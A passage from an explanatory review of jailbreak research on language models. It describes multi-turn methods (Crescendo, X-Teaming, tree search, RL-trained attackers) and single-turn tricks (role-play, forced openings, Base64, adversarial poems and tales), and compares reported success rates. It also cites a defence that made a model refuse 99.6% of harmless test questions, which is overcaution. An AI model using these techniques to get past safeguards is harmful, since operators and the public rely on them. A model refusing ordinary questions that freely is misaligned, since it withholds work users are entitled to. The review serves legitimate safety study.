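*Chain of Attack* (2024) replaces this kind of verdict with a measurement during the conversation. After each reply, the program scores how similar in meaning the reply is to the goal. It compares that score with the scores of the previous reply and of the reply the target gives to the same message in a fresh chat. If the new reply scores higher than both, the program keeps the message. If the new reply is further from the goal than the previous one, but the fresh-chat reply is closer, the history seems to be hindering the attack, and the program removes the last message. In all other cases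 it rewrites the current one. Against the shop's chatbot, the question about mistyped codes would count as progress only if it drew a reply closer to the goal after the chat about staff rewards than it would in a fresh chat.

Foot-in-the-Door is named after a sales technique based on the idea that people are more likely to agree to a big request after agreeing to a small one. The method prepares a series of requests that runs from harmless to forbidden. It detects refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". After a refusal, it either presses the target to bring its answer into line with the message or adds an intermediate request so that the next step is smaller.

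ActorBreaker first lists "actors", meaning people or things connected with the goal, then plans a conversation around one of them. For the discount code, the actors might be the store manager, the payroll clerk and the till. If the conversation about the manager fails, the attack restarts with the payroll clerk.

X-Teaming writes a fuller plan for each attempt, with a persona, a situation, an approach and an outline of every turn. Its rule for advancing is also stricter, because a reply must score higher than any earlier one. When a message falls short, a language model criticises it, turns the criticism into advice and rewrites the message, using a separate call for each step.

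| Method | Strategy | When it writes messages | Judge | Refinement | Flow control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | Fixed | During the conversation | 1 to 5 | Rewrites in light of the reply | Retries after a refusal |
| Chain of Attack | Fixed | Beforehand | Yes or no | Rewrites in light of the reply | Follows similarity to the goal |
| Foot-in-the-Door | Fixed | Beforehand | Yes or no | Adds an intermediate step | Retries after a refusal |
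| ActorBreaker | New for each goal | Beforehand | 1 to 5 | Rewrites in light of the reply | Retries after a refusal, then changes actor |
| X-Teaming | New for each goal | During the conversation | 1 to 5 | Criticises, then rewrites | Advances only on a new best score |

### Which parts matter most

The parts are interchangeable, so Zhang and colleagues started with Crescendo, replaced one part at a time with its counterpart from another method, and measured the effect on attacks against GPT-4o. They kept the judge and the search budget fixed because changing either one alone can change how the methods rank.

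Prompt generation mattered most. Every substitute for Crescendo's generator lowered the success rate substantially, while better refinement and flow control brought moderate gains. Crescendo and X-Teaming, the two methods that write their messages during the conversation, had the best generators, which suggests that reading the replies before writing the next message helps.

The experiment was limited to one target. Zhang and colleagues also had to simplify the parts to make them fit together, so Chain of Attack lost its ability to step back and ActorBreaker got only one actor. They chose the best generator first and tested the other parts with it, so they could have missed a refinement method that works well only with a different generator.

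They also tested whether an attacker needs different strategies. X-Teaming used a new plan for each run, while Crescendo reused a single plan and relied on chance to vary the wording. Crescendo reached a high success rate within a few runs and X-Teaming improved more slowly, but both ended at about the same rate. X-Teaming's opening messages were slightly more varied than Crescendo's. Averaged over all turns, this difference almost disappeared on Llama 3 70B, perhaps because conversations with the same goal become similar as they continue.

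Zhang and colleagues combined Crescendo's generator with X-Teaming's refinement and flow control, and tested the result, CrescendoX, on 159 harmful goals from HarmBench. It beat both original methods on 19 of 21 target models. On GPT-5, it achieved 39% of the goals, compared with 25% for Crescendo and 33% for X-Teaming. Some margins were tiny, such as a single goal over Crescendo on Gemini 3 Pro.

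Both exceptions were Claude models from Anthropic. Crescendo reached 49 of the 159 goals on Claude Sonnet 4.5, CrescendoX reached 39 and X-Teaming only five. The order was the same on Claude Haiku 4.5. X-Teaming's flow control may explain its poor results, since an attack that waits for a new best score can use its whole budget on retries against a model that mostly refuses. Zhang and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

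### Searching many conversations at once

All five methods follow one conversation at a time. But a program that reaches the target through an API can usually copy a conversation and continue each copy differently. *Tempest* (Zhou and Arel, 2025) uses this to run a tree search. At each turn, the attacker model writes several possible next messages for every open conversation, and a judge scores each reply from 0 (safe) to 10 (fully harmful). Tempest drops the conversations that are making no progress and continues those with the highest total scores.

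The search can also use information from one branch in another. Suppose the attacker asks the shop's chatbot about mistyped codes in one copy of the conversation and poses as an auditor in another. Once the chatbot reveals in the first copy that codes begin with the name of a tree, the attacker can mention trees in the second.

Zhou and Arel report success rates of 100% on GPT-3.5-Turbo, 97% on GPT-4 and 92% on Llama-3.1-70B for the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, another standard test set. Each conversation had at most five turns. Most of the gain came from searching in parallel. Against GPT-4, the success rate was 41% with one branch and 97% with five.

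Zhou and Arel count each Tempest run as a single attempt, which makes the method look better than it is. One run against GPT-4 used about 48 queries, while one Crescendo conversation used six and succeeded 32% of the time. Ten Crescendo conversations used 60 queries and reached 71%, so the fair comparison is between Tempest's 97% and Crescendo's 71%. The definition of success is also loose. One passage requires a reply that scores 10, but another only requires the partial scores to add up past a threshold. Under the second rule, five vague hints about the discount code could count as a success. Zhou and Arel add in a footnote that an AI system made the main intellectual contribution to the work.

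### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

The attacker models described so far follow written instructions. Reinforcement learning lets a model find its own way of attacking. It tries several conversations for the same goal, a judge rewards each one, and training makes the messages in the better conversations more likely. In the usual version, the credit for conversation *i* depends on how its reward R<sub>i</sub> compares with the rest of its group:

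A<sub>i</sub> = (R<sub>i</sub> − mean(R)) / std(R).

A conversation that does worse than average gets negative credit, which makes its messages less likely.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SEMA*, trained an attacker that writes all its messages in advance. During training it learns from the target's replies, but in use it never reads them, so the finished attack is multi-turn and static. The reward depends on the last reply:

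R = ½ × alignment × (risk + detail),

where each quantity lies between 0 and 1. Alignment measures whether the reply still answers the original request. Because it multiplies everything else, a long and alarming reply about the wrong subject earns nothing.

That term guards against intent drift, in which a conversation slides into something harmless. When Feng and colleagues rewarded the attacker only for avoiding refusals, it learned to ask innocent questions that were never refused but never produced a jailbreak. Methods that aren't trained can drift too. In the same tests, ActorBreaker (under its earlier name, ActorAttack) avoided a refusal on 88% of requests to the open-weight model GPT-oss-20B, but a language-model judge counted only 6.5% as successes. One of its conversations was supposed to produce a guide to identity theft but ended with a question about how a famous fraudster had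 influenced modern security.

SEMA succeeded on an average of 80% of AdvBench requests across Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini. But Feng and colleagues trained it on 80% of AdvBench, so its 75% average on HarmBench is a better guide to how well it works. SEMA succeeded less often against GPT-oss-20B, on 36% of AdvBench requests, compared with 21% for Crescendo on the same model.

The comparison with other methods also needs care, because Feng and colleagues had Crescendo and most of its rivals write their messages while talking to GPT-4.1-mini, even when the final target was a different model. When the target was Llama, Crescendo was therefore following up on answers that Llama hadn't given. The comparison was fairer on GPT-4.1-mini, and SEMA still scored 83% to Crescendo's 48.5%. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a good attacker must read the replies. SEMA may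 have learned during training which replies to expect, which would let it adapt before the conversation starts.

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TROJail*, trained an attacker that does read each reply. Because success comes only at the end, it doesn't show which earlier messages helped, so they added two smaller rewards for each turn. The first gives credit for replies that move towards harm but nothing for a refusal, and the second rises as replies get closer in meaning to the goal. In the shop example, the question about mistyped codes would now earn a reward by itself.

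The attacker's success rate averaged 86% across three test sets and four open-weight models with seven to nine billion parameters, counting the best of three attempts at each goal. When only the last reply was rewarded, the average was 81%, so most of the attacker's success came from training on whole conversations. Training against a harder target also transferred better to other models. An attacker trained against Gemma 2 averaged 85% on the other three models, while one trained against Mistral, the easiest to break, averaged 56%.

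Longer conversations helped both attackers up to a point. TROJail trained with a limit of five turns but kept improving up to seven or eight. SEMA did best when trained with up to seven turns and got worse with ten, possibly because the small attacker model in that test couldn't write ten good messages in a row.

### How people steer a conversation

Someone typing by hand runs the same loop without writing down a score. The programs use moves similar to the most common human ones, partly because their developers copied them from people. Zhou and Arel, for example, gave their attacker model a list of tactics that human jailbreakers had discovered and shared.

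A person can refine a request by intuition, reframing it after a refusal as the shop's attacker did by turning a demand for the code into a question about typing errors. A person can also change the whole purpose of the conversation, which none of the programs does in a single retry. X-Teaming, for instance, has to restart before it can use a new plan.

Another tactic is to adopt a persona. The tester might claim to be a trainee on a first shift and answer the chatbot's questions in character. A single prompt can do little more than state the persona, but over several turns the tester can add details to it before asking for anything. X-Teaming includes a persona in every plan for the same purpose.

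People also split a task into parts. Jigsaw Puzzle automates one version of this by scattering the words of a request over several messages. In Feng and colleagues' tests, it succeeded on 59% of AdvBench requests against GPT-4.1-mini, the highest rate of any existing method, but on under 1% against GPT-oss-20B, so this kind of trick seems to work only until a model learns to recognise it.

A tester can split the answer as well as the question. The tester could ask which tree the code names, ask separately about the digits, and then combine the two on paper. No single reply would contain the whole code, and many automated judges score one reply at a time, so published success rates may undercount this tactic. Cisco's tests of open-weight models measured several conversational strategies separately, including ones like these.

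### Why it works

Conversational jailbreaks are usually thought to work because the attacker's intent isn't visible in any single message. Models learn to refuse requests that look harmful, and a question about mistyped codes doesn't look harmful.

The conversations in *MultiBreak* (2026), a collection of multi-turn attacks, exposed more failures than single prompts written for the same goals. But a separate attack program wrote the single prompts, so the gap could reflect how good that program was.

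Xiong and colleagues ran a more direct test. They took existing attack conversations and inserted one extra message at the start or in the middle, keeping the attacker's other messages fixed. Mildly harmful insertions made the final reply more harmful, while openly harmful ones made it much less harmful, apparently because they triggered a refusal that the attack didn't recover from. So hiding the intent helps the attacker, although the best early messages aren't completely innocent.

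In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) studied the internal activity of two versions of Llama-3-8B. One had ordinary safety training, and the other had extra protection called circuit breakers, which disrupt the model's internal activity when it starts to produce something harmful. For each version, they trained a probe, a small classifier that labels this activity as harmful or benign. The probes were over 99% accurate on single exchanges not used in training.

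Bullwinkel and colleagues then applied the probes to the final replies of five successful Crescendo conversations, keeping each reply's wording the same but varying how much of the history the model could see. In four of the five conversations, adding one earlier exchange sharply reduced the share of the reply that the probes classified as harmful. With the full history, the replies registered as mostly benign. The researchers acknowledge that because the probes were trained on single exchanges, they may be detecting some other difference between those and long conversations.

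A second idea is that a model builds on its own earlier replies as if they were already accepted. Russinovich and colleagues suggested this when they introduced Crescendo, citing models' tendency to pay attention to recent text, "especially text generated by the LLM itself". Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the idea by pasting each whole conversation into one user message, so that nothing marked the earlier replies as the model's own. The probe readings hardly changed, and the attack generally still worked.

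Who wrote the earlier replies therefore seems to matter very little, at least in these two models. Their content matters more, but not always. When Bullwinkel and colleagues hid the earlier replies from the model and left the user's messages in place, some final replies registered as more harmful and others barely changed. The shop example shows why an attacker still needs the conversation. Writing down that the codes begin with a tree's name would help the attacker, but the attacker doesn't know this until the chatbot says so.

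The third explanation is that defences may check each message separately. In *THRD*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied two defences designed for single prompts, PROACT and SAGE, at every turn to Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. Both cut Tempest's success rate on HarmBench from about 84% to under 7%. But against X-Teaming on Qwen, the success rate was still 64% with PROACT and 86% with SAGE. SAGE did better on Llama, where X-Teaming's success rate was 17.5%, but it also made the model refuse 99.6% of the harmless questions in XSTest, a test of excessive caution, up from 16%.

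Checking each message separately is therefore a weakness against some conversational attacks, but Tempest's messages seem to be recognizable as attacks even on their own. X-Teaming's attacks are harder to detect at the start. A filter that Ma and colleagues built to follow the whole conversation flagged only 18% of X-Teaming's attacks on Qwen and 29% of those on Llama at the first message, but nearly all of them by the third.

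Defences trained into the model can also fail against conversational attacks. Circuit breakers, one such defence, had limited unfamiliar single-turn attacks to an average success rate of 3.8%. But when Bullwinkel and colleagues ran automated Crescendo attacks on a version of Llama protected by circuit breakers, 54% succeeded, compared with 64% on the ordinary version.

All these tests used small open-weight models, and commercial products may not share the weakness. Constitutional Classifiers++, for example, checks each output in the context of the conversation, so this weakness wouldn't explain an attack that got past it.

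## How do single-turn attacks work, and what did the poetry experiments show?

In a single-turn attack, the attacker has only one prompt, so they can't build up to a request over a conversation. They either disguise the request or give the model a strong reason to comply. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) argued in *Jailbroken* that these approaches work because of two weaknesses in how developers train models to refuse. Many researchers have since adopted their account, including the Italian group that tested poetry.

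### Two weaknesses in safety training

Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. A prompt can set these aims against each other. Wei and colleagues call this weakness competing objectives. Suppose the tester tells the shop's chatbot to start its answer with a cheerful agreement, then asks for the staff discount code. The chatbot follows the instruction about how to start because it is harmless. After that, it is unlikely to refuse, because people who open that way rarely go on to say no.

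Wei and colleagues tested whether the opening mattered by replacing it with "Hello!", and GPT-4 stopped giving the harmful answers. In another successful attack, they told the model not to use the apologies and stock words that refusals usually contain. When they reversed these rules and encouraged apologies, the attack failed on every request.

Role-play exploits the same weakness. DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a widely shared early jailbreak, gave ChatGPT detailed instructions for playing a character of that name, so that staying in character conflicted with refusing.

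The other weakness is mismatched generalisation. A model learns language from an enormous range of text but learns to refuse from a much smaller set of examples, so it can understand a request in a form that its safety training never covered. The shop's chatbot might refuse a plain request for the code and answer the same request in Morse. Wei and colleagues' main example was Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols. GPT-4 could follow instructions in Base64 and answered harmful requests written that way, probably because nobody had trained it to refuse them in that form.

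| Method | What the tester does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | Gives the model a character who would answer | Competing objectives |
| Required opening | Tells the model to begin by agreeing | Competing objectives |
| Banned refusals | Forbids apologies and other stock phrases | Competing objectives |
| Stated good purpose | Says the answer is for research or teaching | Competing objectives |
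| Encoding | Writes the request in a cipher, Base64 or Morse | Mismatched generalisation |
| Rare language | Translates it into a language with little safety training | Mismatched generalisation |
| Altered words | Splits sensitive words or swaps in synonyms | Mismatched generalisation |
| Change of style | Rewrites it as a poem, a story or an official memo | Mismatched generalisation |

Many real attacks belong in both groups. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests whether methods that models resist individually succeed when combined. Some testers also write an entire invented conversation into one prompt.

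In 2023, Wei and colleagues tested their attacks on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. They used 32 requests adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming, then 317 more that GPT-4 had written. Attacks based on the two weaknesses succeeded on more than 96% of the requests, including all 32 from the developers' tests. They also argued that making models larger wouldn't solve the problem by itself. A larger model can read more obscure kinds of text, so unless its safety training expands too, an attacker has more ways to write a harmful request.

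Those three models are long out of date, but ciphers are still in use. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) draws on 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which use ciphers. Most of the 28 came from experienced red-teamers attacking deployed safeguards. The researchers chose the jailbreaks for variety, so the proportion doesn't show how often attackers rely on ciphers.

The theory explains jailbreaks better than it predicts them. Wei and colleagues did use it to invent attacks that beat the existing ones. But almost any odd text could fall outside a model's safety training, and testers can't use the theory to predict whether a poem will work better than a list, so researchers had to test poems directly. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) tries to make the theory more precise by looking at which kinds of language each stage of training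 covers.

### The poetry study

Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) wrote 20 poems by hand, in English and Italian, for *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*. Each poem sets a short metaphorical scene and ends with one explicit instruction. They published a harmless sample, which has a few lines about a baker's secret oven and then an instruction to describe how to make a layered cake. The instructions in the real poems were requests for help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulating people, or "loss of control", which includes an AI system copying itself to other computers.

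For a larger test, the researchers took 1,200 harmful prompts from AILuminate, 100 in each of its 12 hazard categories. A language model, DeepSeek-R1, rewrote each prompt as a poem in a single pass, with five of the handwritten poems as examples of style. The researchers discarded the poems (under 1%) that had drifted into a different hazard category.

Bisconti and colleagues sent each prompt once to each of 25 models from nine providers, with the providers' default settings and no follow-up. The AILuminate prompts and their verse versions produced about 60,000 replies. Three open-weight models labelled each reply safe or unsafe, and the majority decided the label. Five people also labelled 600 of the replies, giving 2,100 human labels. The researchers report strong agreement between the human and model labels but don't give a figure.

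The handwritten poems got unsafe replies in 310 of 500 attempts (62%). On AILuminate, the rate was 8% for the prose prompts and 43% for the converted poems. The last column of the table below averages the results for each provider's models.

| Provider | AILuminate in prose | AILuminate in verse | Handwritten poems |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 10% | 72% | 92% |
| Mistral AI | 22% | 71% | 87% |
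| Google | 9% | 66% | 88% |
| Qwen | 6% | 62% | 80% |
| Moonshot AI | 6% | 52% | 75% |
| Meta | 8% | 47% | 70% |
| xAI | 12% | 35% | 40% |
| OpenAI | 2% | 9% | 26% |
| Anthropic | 2% | 5% | 30% |
| **All 25 models** | **8%** | **43%** | **62%** |

The abstract says that verse raised success rates by up to 18 times, while the introduction says up to three times. Overall, the success rate rose from 8.08% to 43.07%, a factor of 5.3. Only Qwen3-Max, which rose from 2.93% to 55.44%, comes near the 18-fold figure. The threefold figure is about right for Mistral and xAI but too low for most other providers.

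Verse made 24 of the 25 models less safe on AILuminate. The exception was Claude Haiku 4.5, whose failure rate fell from 2.27% to 0.60%. The "universal" in the paper's title refers to a method that works to some extent on every provider's models. Each poem contains a single request, so none is a universal jailbreak in the usual sense.

Differences within a provider can be as large as those between providers. OpenAI's two open-weight models gave unsafe replies to 65% and 50% of the handwritten poems, while its three GPT-5 models did so for 10%, 5% and 0%. These figures are rough because there were only 20 poems. Two unsafe replies in 20 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 32%. Each poem was also tried only once on each model, so a poem that got a safe reply might have worked on a second attempt.

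Bisconti and colleagues suggest that smaller models resist poems better, perhaps because they can't work out the request in the poem. The GPT-5 models fit this idea, with the full-size model failing on 6.1% of the converted poems, GPT-5 Mini on 3.7% and GPT-5 Nano on 1.5%. But OpenAI's open-weight models show the opposite pattern. The 20-billion-parameter model failed on 23% of the converted poems and the 120-billion-parameter model on 9%. A model's maker is a better guide to its results than its size.

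By type of harm, verse had the largest effect on privacy violations, where failures rose from 8% to 53%, and the smallest on sexual content, where they rose from 12% to 37%. Among the handwritten poems, the ones about inserting malicious code and cracking passwords each worked on 84% of the models, while the one about psychological abuse worked on 24%. Each of those topics had only one poem, so the difference may come from the poems as much as from the topics.

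### Was it the verse?

DW's *AI language models duped by poems* (2025) reported that the result surprised the researchers and that the reason wasn't entirely clear. Unlike an ordinary request, verse uses metaphor, avoids blunt words, breaks its lines in odd places and usually takes longer to get to the point. Any of these differences could confuse a model.

A good test would compare the poems with other rewrites of the same requests, such as a metaphor in prose, a rambling letter or a plain paraphrase of equal length. Bisconti and colleagues did not do this. They compared their results with those of MLCommons, the body behind AILuminate. MLCommons's jailbreak rewrites raised failures from 20% to 40%, while the poems raised them by 35 percentage points. But MLCommons used different judges, and Bisconti and colleagues acknowledge that the two sets of labels may not be equivalent.

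Queiroz (2025) makes the missing controls a central objection in *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs*. Queiroz argues that unless researchers vary metre, rhyme and line breaks separately, nobody can tell whether the attacks work because of verse or just because of novelty and complexity. Despite its title, the paper contains no experiment in Portuguese, but it proposes one that would vary the number of syllables and the position of the stresses. Queiroz also suspects, but didn't test, that experimental prose in the manner of Gertrude Stein or James Joyce would work better than verse, because a model can recognise a poem by its line breaks.

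The 62% success rate for the handwritten poems has no baseline. The study's first hypothesis describes matched pairs of prose and verse, but the paper gives no prose results for those 20 requests. Readers therefore can't tell how much the verse added, or whether the handwritten poems beat the converted ones because people write better poems or because the requests were easier.

A later experiment by the same group suggests that the missing baseline could matter. In *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) gave one model, Qwen3-14B, 20 poems with matching prose versions, covering the same four areas of risk. Seven of the poems and six of the prose versions got unsafe replies, so at least some requests of this kind succeed without poetry. They don't say whether these were the original poems, and 20 pairs on one model can't settle much.

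Their main experiment used AILuminate, where the same model's failure rate rose from 10% in prose to 47% in verse. Sorokoletova and colleagues tried to find the feature responsible by removing poetic devices from the poems in 30 prose-poem pairs and adding them to the prose. Removing rhyme led to refusals for five of the 30 poems. Adding rhyme to the prose turned seven refusals into unsafe replies, but all seven rhyming versions also replaced words that usually trigger a refusal, so rhyme may not have been the cause.

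They then put the explicit vocabulary back into the poems and took it out of the prose, which changed the outcomes, while swapping in fairly neutral words didn't. In the shop's case, a chatbot that has learned to refuse requests containing "discount code" may not react to "the word that makes the bread cost less". Sorokoletova and colleagues conclude that no single poetic device is enough, and that the attack works by combining many instances of odd phrasing and softened vocabulary. That explanation fits mismatched generalisation well, but it implies that poetry is just one convenient way to avoid alarming words.

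They also tested whether the model fails to distinguish poems from prose. They recorded its attention, a measure of how heavily it weighs each part of the prompt as it writes, and trained classifiers on the recordings. One classifier told poems from prose with 98.5% accuracy. Others predicted whether the reply would be unsafe, but were right only about two-thirds of the time. So the model does distinguish poems from prose, but this doesn't lead it to refuse. Attention is only one part of the model, however, and refusals may depend mostly on other parts.

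The poems differed from the prose prompts in length as well as style. They were on average 3.3 times as long, and nobody compared them with prose of the same length. Sorokoletova and colleagues print the instructions for the rewriting model, which include masking the request and making the poem ask for practical guidance. Those changes go beyond style, and some of the original prompts may not have asked for practical guidance. Bisconti and colleagues say their own rewriting step added no further disguise, but if they used similar instructions, their test wasn't purely a test of style either.

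### What counted as unsafe

The definition of success was broad. A reply was unsafe if it contained instructions, technical details or useful advice for causing harm, or if it showed "affirmative or compliant engagement with a harmful request". Under that last rule, the shop's chatbot could fail by agreeing to reveal the code, even if it never revealed it. Timm and colleagues' checklist rule wouldn't count agreement alone as a failure.

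Bisconti and colleagues reply that their labelling was cautious and that the true rates are probably higher. They point out that they measured an 8% failure rate on the prose prompts, while MLCommons had reported 20%. But a judge that labels prose cautiously could still overcount failures on poems. A model that receives a poem about a baker's oven may explain the metaphor at length without giving any harmful help, and a judge could mistake that explanation for compliance. The prose prompts would rarely expose this error.

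Queiroz also points out that the method is somewhat circular, because language models wrote most of the poems and judged the replies. All three judges were among the 25 models tested, and one of them, DeepSeek-R1, had written the converted poems. It's hard to say whether this would raise or lower the measured rate. A judge that doesn't detect the harm in a poem might not detect it in the reply either, which would lower the rate.

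These problems are unlikely to account for the whole effect. If verse made no difference, the judges would have had to mislabel about 38% of the safe replies to poems as unsafe to turn a true rate of 8% into a measured 43%. The judges used by Timm and colleagues and by Chao and colleagues raised false alarms far less often than that. So putting the AILuminate prompts through this rewriting step very probably made most of the models give unsafe replies more often, although the size of the increase is uncertain.

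### Poems that outsiders can't read

Icaro Lab has not published the 20 handwritten poems. Security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Prompt Injection Through Poetry* (Schneier on Security) that the researchers "should release their data". Queiroz likewise complains that other researchers can't verify a result without seeing the prompts.

In a later paper on stories, *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2026) say they avoid full disclosure because the prompts and replies are harmful and publishing them would make the attack easy to repeat. They say their description is enough for qualified professionals to reproduce the set-up. Researchers can also ask for controlled access, which the lab grants case by case at its discretion.

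It is reasonable to withhold a poem that asks about nerve agents and works on most commercial models. That doesn't explain why the prose results are missing, since the lab could have published them as 25 percentages without revealing any of the poems. Another laboratory could approximate the converted poems, because AILuminate is partly public and the method is simple. But nobody outside the lab can check the 62% from the other half of the study without the lab's permission, and that is the figure in most of the headlines.

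According to MLex, the lab is a joint project of Sapienza University of Rome and DEXAI, a company that evaluates AI safety. MLex also reports that the researchers think the leading developers' safeguards fall short of what the EU's AI Act requires, a conclusion that would help DEXAI's business. A reader of Schneier's blog passed on criticism from David Gerard, who called the paper an advertisement and objected to its use of chatbots. Another reader answered that using a machine to write the poems showed how little effort the attack takes. That is a fair defence of machine-written poems, but it doesn't justify using machines as judges.

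### Tales, theology and newer models

In a follow-up on stories, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues sent 40 handwritten cyberpunk tales to the original 25 models and Gemini 3 Pro. Each tale hides a harmful procedure in its plot, usually as a mentor's advice to the hero. In the prompt, the tale is followed by a request for a literary analysis based on the work of Vladimir Propp, a Russian scholar who broke folktales down into a fixed sequence of plot functions. To complete the analysis, the model has to spell out the procedure.

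The tales succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 62% for the poems. They also worked much better on some models that had resisted verse. GPT-5 failed on 10% of the poems but 43% of the tales, and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 10% and 33%. The researchers attribute the poems' success mainly to mismatched generalisation. They think tales add competing objectives, because they give the model a legitimate piece of analysis to do, but they expect both weaknesses to contribute to both attacks.

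The 71% is hard to interpret for two reasons. Some tables are captioned as covering only the ten best-performing tales, yet they give the same overall figure as the table for all 40. More importantly, the tales already contain part of the harmful procedure, so the success rate doesn't show how much the models added. If the tester writes half the discount code into a story and the chatbot repeats that half in its analysis, the tester has learned nothing.

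In April 2026 the group tested 31 newer models in *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026). They had a language model rewrite AILuminate prompts in five styles: a cyberpunk tale, a bureaucratic document, a fragmented text that needs interpreting, a medieval theological debate and a stream-of-consciousness memoir. Direct requests succeeded 3.8% of the time and the rewritten ones about 55%. The theological debate worked best, at 65%, and the memoir worst, at 37%.

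That 28-point spread is some evidence that the particular style matters, not just its unfamiliarity. But each style came with its own task, such as settling the debate or psychoanalysing the narrator, so the tasks may account for the difference.

Failure rates varied even more between models than between styles. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed on 9% of the rewritten prompts, Claude Opus 4.6 on 16%, GPT-5.4 on 30% and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 73%. On weapons of mass destruction, neither Claude model failed on any prompts, compared with 24% for GPT-5.4 and 61% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The judges' instructions probably inflated the totals. Galisai and colleagues told them to choose "unsafe" whenever they were uncertain, and showed them the reply without the request. A long commentary on an imaginary theological dispute is more likely to leave a judge uncertain than a plain refusal is.

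None of the five styles is verse, so this wasn't a retest of the poems, and nobody seems to have published one on a model released in 2026. A different single-turn attack, one-shot persuasion, has had little success against recent Claude models. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that, with no feedback or second try, it worked in 3.0% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.8, 0.4% on Fable 5 and 7.6% on Fable 5.1. Fixed templates worked even less often. But a model that resists persuasion may still be vulnerable to poems, because a poem disguises the request instead of giving the model reasons to answer it.

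## How much more often do models fail in conversation than on a single prompt?

Cisco, the networking company, has tested 23 models with single prompts and in conversation. The eight open-weight models failed about five times as often in conversation, on average. Among the 15 closed models, GPT-5.4 failed nine times as often in conversation, while three Amazon models failed less often. But Cisco used different prompts for the two formats. Two other groups gave the same models the same requests in both formats and found average gaps of about 3 to 13 percentage points.

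### Human testers against the defences of 2024

In 2024, the developers of several new defences reported that automated single-prompt attacks almost never succeeded. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), experienced red-teamers from Scale AI attacked four of these defences in conversation. Most of the red-teamers had worked on at least three leading models before those models were released.

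All four defences protected the same small model, Llama 3 8B. RR is the circuit-breaker method described earlier, and CYGNET is a closed product from Gray Swan that also uses circuit breakers. LAT (latent adversarial training) trains the model while disturbing its internal activity, and DERTA trains it to refuse even partway through a harmful answer.

Each tester had 30 minutes to make the model produce one of 240 harmful behaviours taken from HarmBench, using an ordinary chat window. If the first tester got only part of the answer, another started again without seeing the earlier attempt. A reviewer checked every claimed success, and if the reviewer rejected it, a further tester tried from scratch. A success counted only if GPT-4o also classified the reply as harmful, which made the final count conservative.

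| Defence | Any of six automated attacks | Human testers |
|---|---|---|
| RR | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| LAT | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DERTA | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| CYGNET | 0% (its developers' figure) | 70.4% |

The abstract reports that human testers had success rates above 70% against defences that automated attacks broke less than 10% of the time. This is true of CYGNET, and of LAT if each automated attack is counted separately, since the best of them reached 5.8%. But human testers succeeded on only about half of the behaviours against RR, and DERTA was already failing badly under automated attack.

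Successful attacks took 13 to 17 minutes on average, depending on the defence, and 92% of them needed more than one turn. Testers commented that RR made the model produce gibberish whenever certain words came up, so they worked out which words triggered it and set up substitutes for them in the conversation before making their requests. One tester's favourite trick against CYGNET was almost useless against LAT, so the tester found another.

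The same team also attacked a model trained with machine unlearning, which is meant to remove dangerous knowledge instead of teaching the model to refuse. The testers had no technical background in biosecurity. They spent 240 hours in total on 43 biology questions and recovered answers to 11 more of them than the six automated attacks combined.

Li and colleagues warn against comparing the human and automated rates one-to-one. The people had several turns and could change how random the model's replies were. The programs had one turn and a fixed budget, although two of them had access to the model's internal workings. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the conversation from the effect of a skilled human attacker. Bullwinkel and colleagues' automated Crescendo attacks against circuit breakers succeeded 54% of the time, close to the human rate against RR. This hints that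 a human attacker wasn't essential, although the two groups used different tests.

The targets are now old. Llama 3 8B was small even in 2024, and Li and colleagues added no filters to it. Other researchers now replay the study's dataset of 537 successful conversations (2,912 prompts) against newer models. *MultiBreak* reports one such replay against GPT-5, in which one automated judge counted 9% of the conversations as successes and another counted 42%. A replay is also static, so the prompts don't change in response to the model's replies, as the original testers' did.

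### Cisco's open-weight models

In *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (November 2025), Chang, Conley and colleagues replaced the human testers with an attacker model and a judge model. They sent 1,024 single prompts to each of eight open-weight models, then ran nearly 500 adaptive conversations, according to Help Net Security's *How attackers use patience to push past AI guardrails*.

On average, attacks succeeded 13.1% of the time with single prompts and 64.2% of the time in conversations. Every model did worse in conversation. Mistral Large 2 had the highest conversational rate, at 92.8%, up from 22.0% on single prompts. Google's Gemma 3 1B had the lowest, at 25.9%, up from 15.3%. Chang and colleagues describe the increase as twofold to tenfold, but the rates they list for individual models rose by factors of 1.7 (Gemma) to 8.5 (Microsoft's Phi-4).

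The researchers think the size of the gap reflects each developer's priorities. Meta, for example, expects the companies that use its Llama models to add their own safeguards, and Llama 3.3's failure rate rose from 16.7% on single prompts to 87.0% in conversation. They credit Gemma's small gap to Google's emphasis on safety. They may be right, but the Gemma model they tested has only one billion parameters, compared with 32 billion for the Qwen model and 70 billion for Llama, and its gap might be small because it is worse at following a long attack to the end. Gemma also failed more than twice as often as Phi-4 on single prompts, which doesn't suggest unusually careful training.

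### Fifteen closed models

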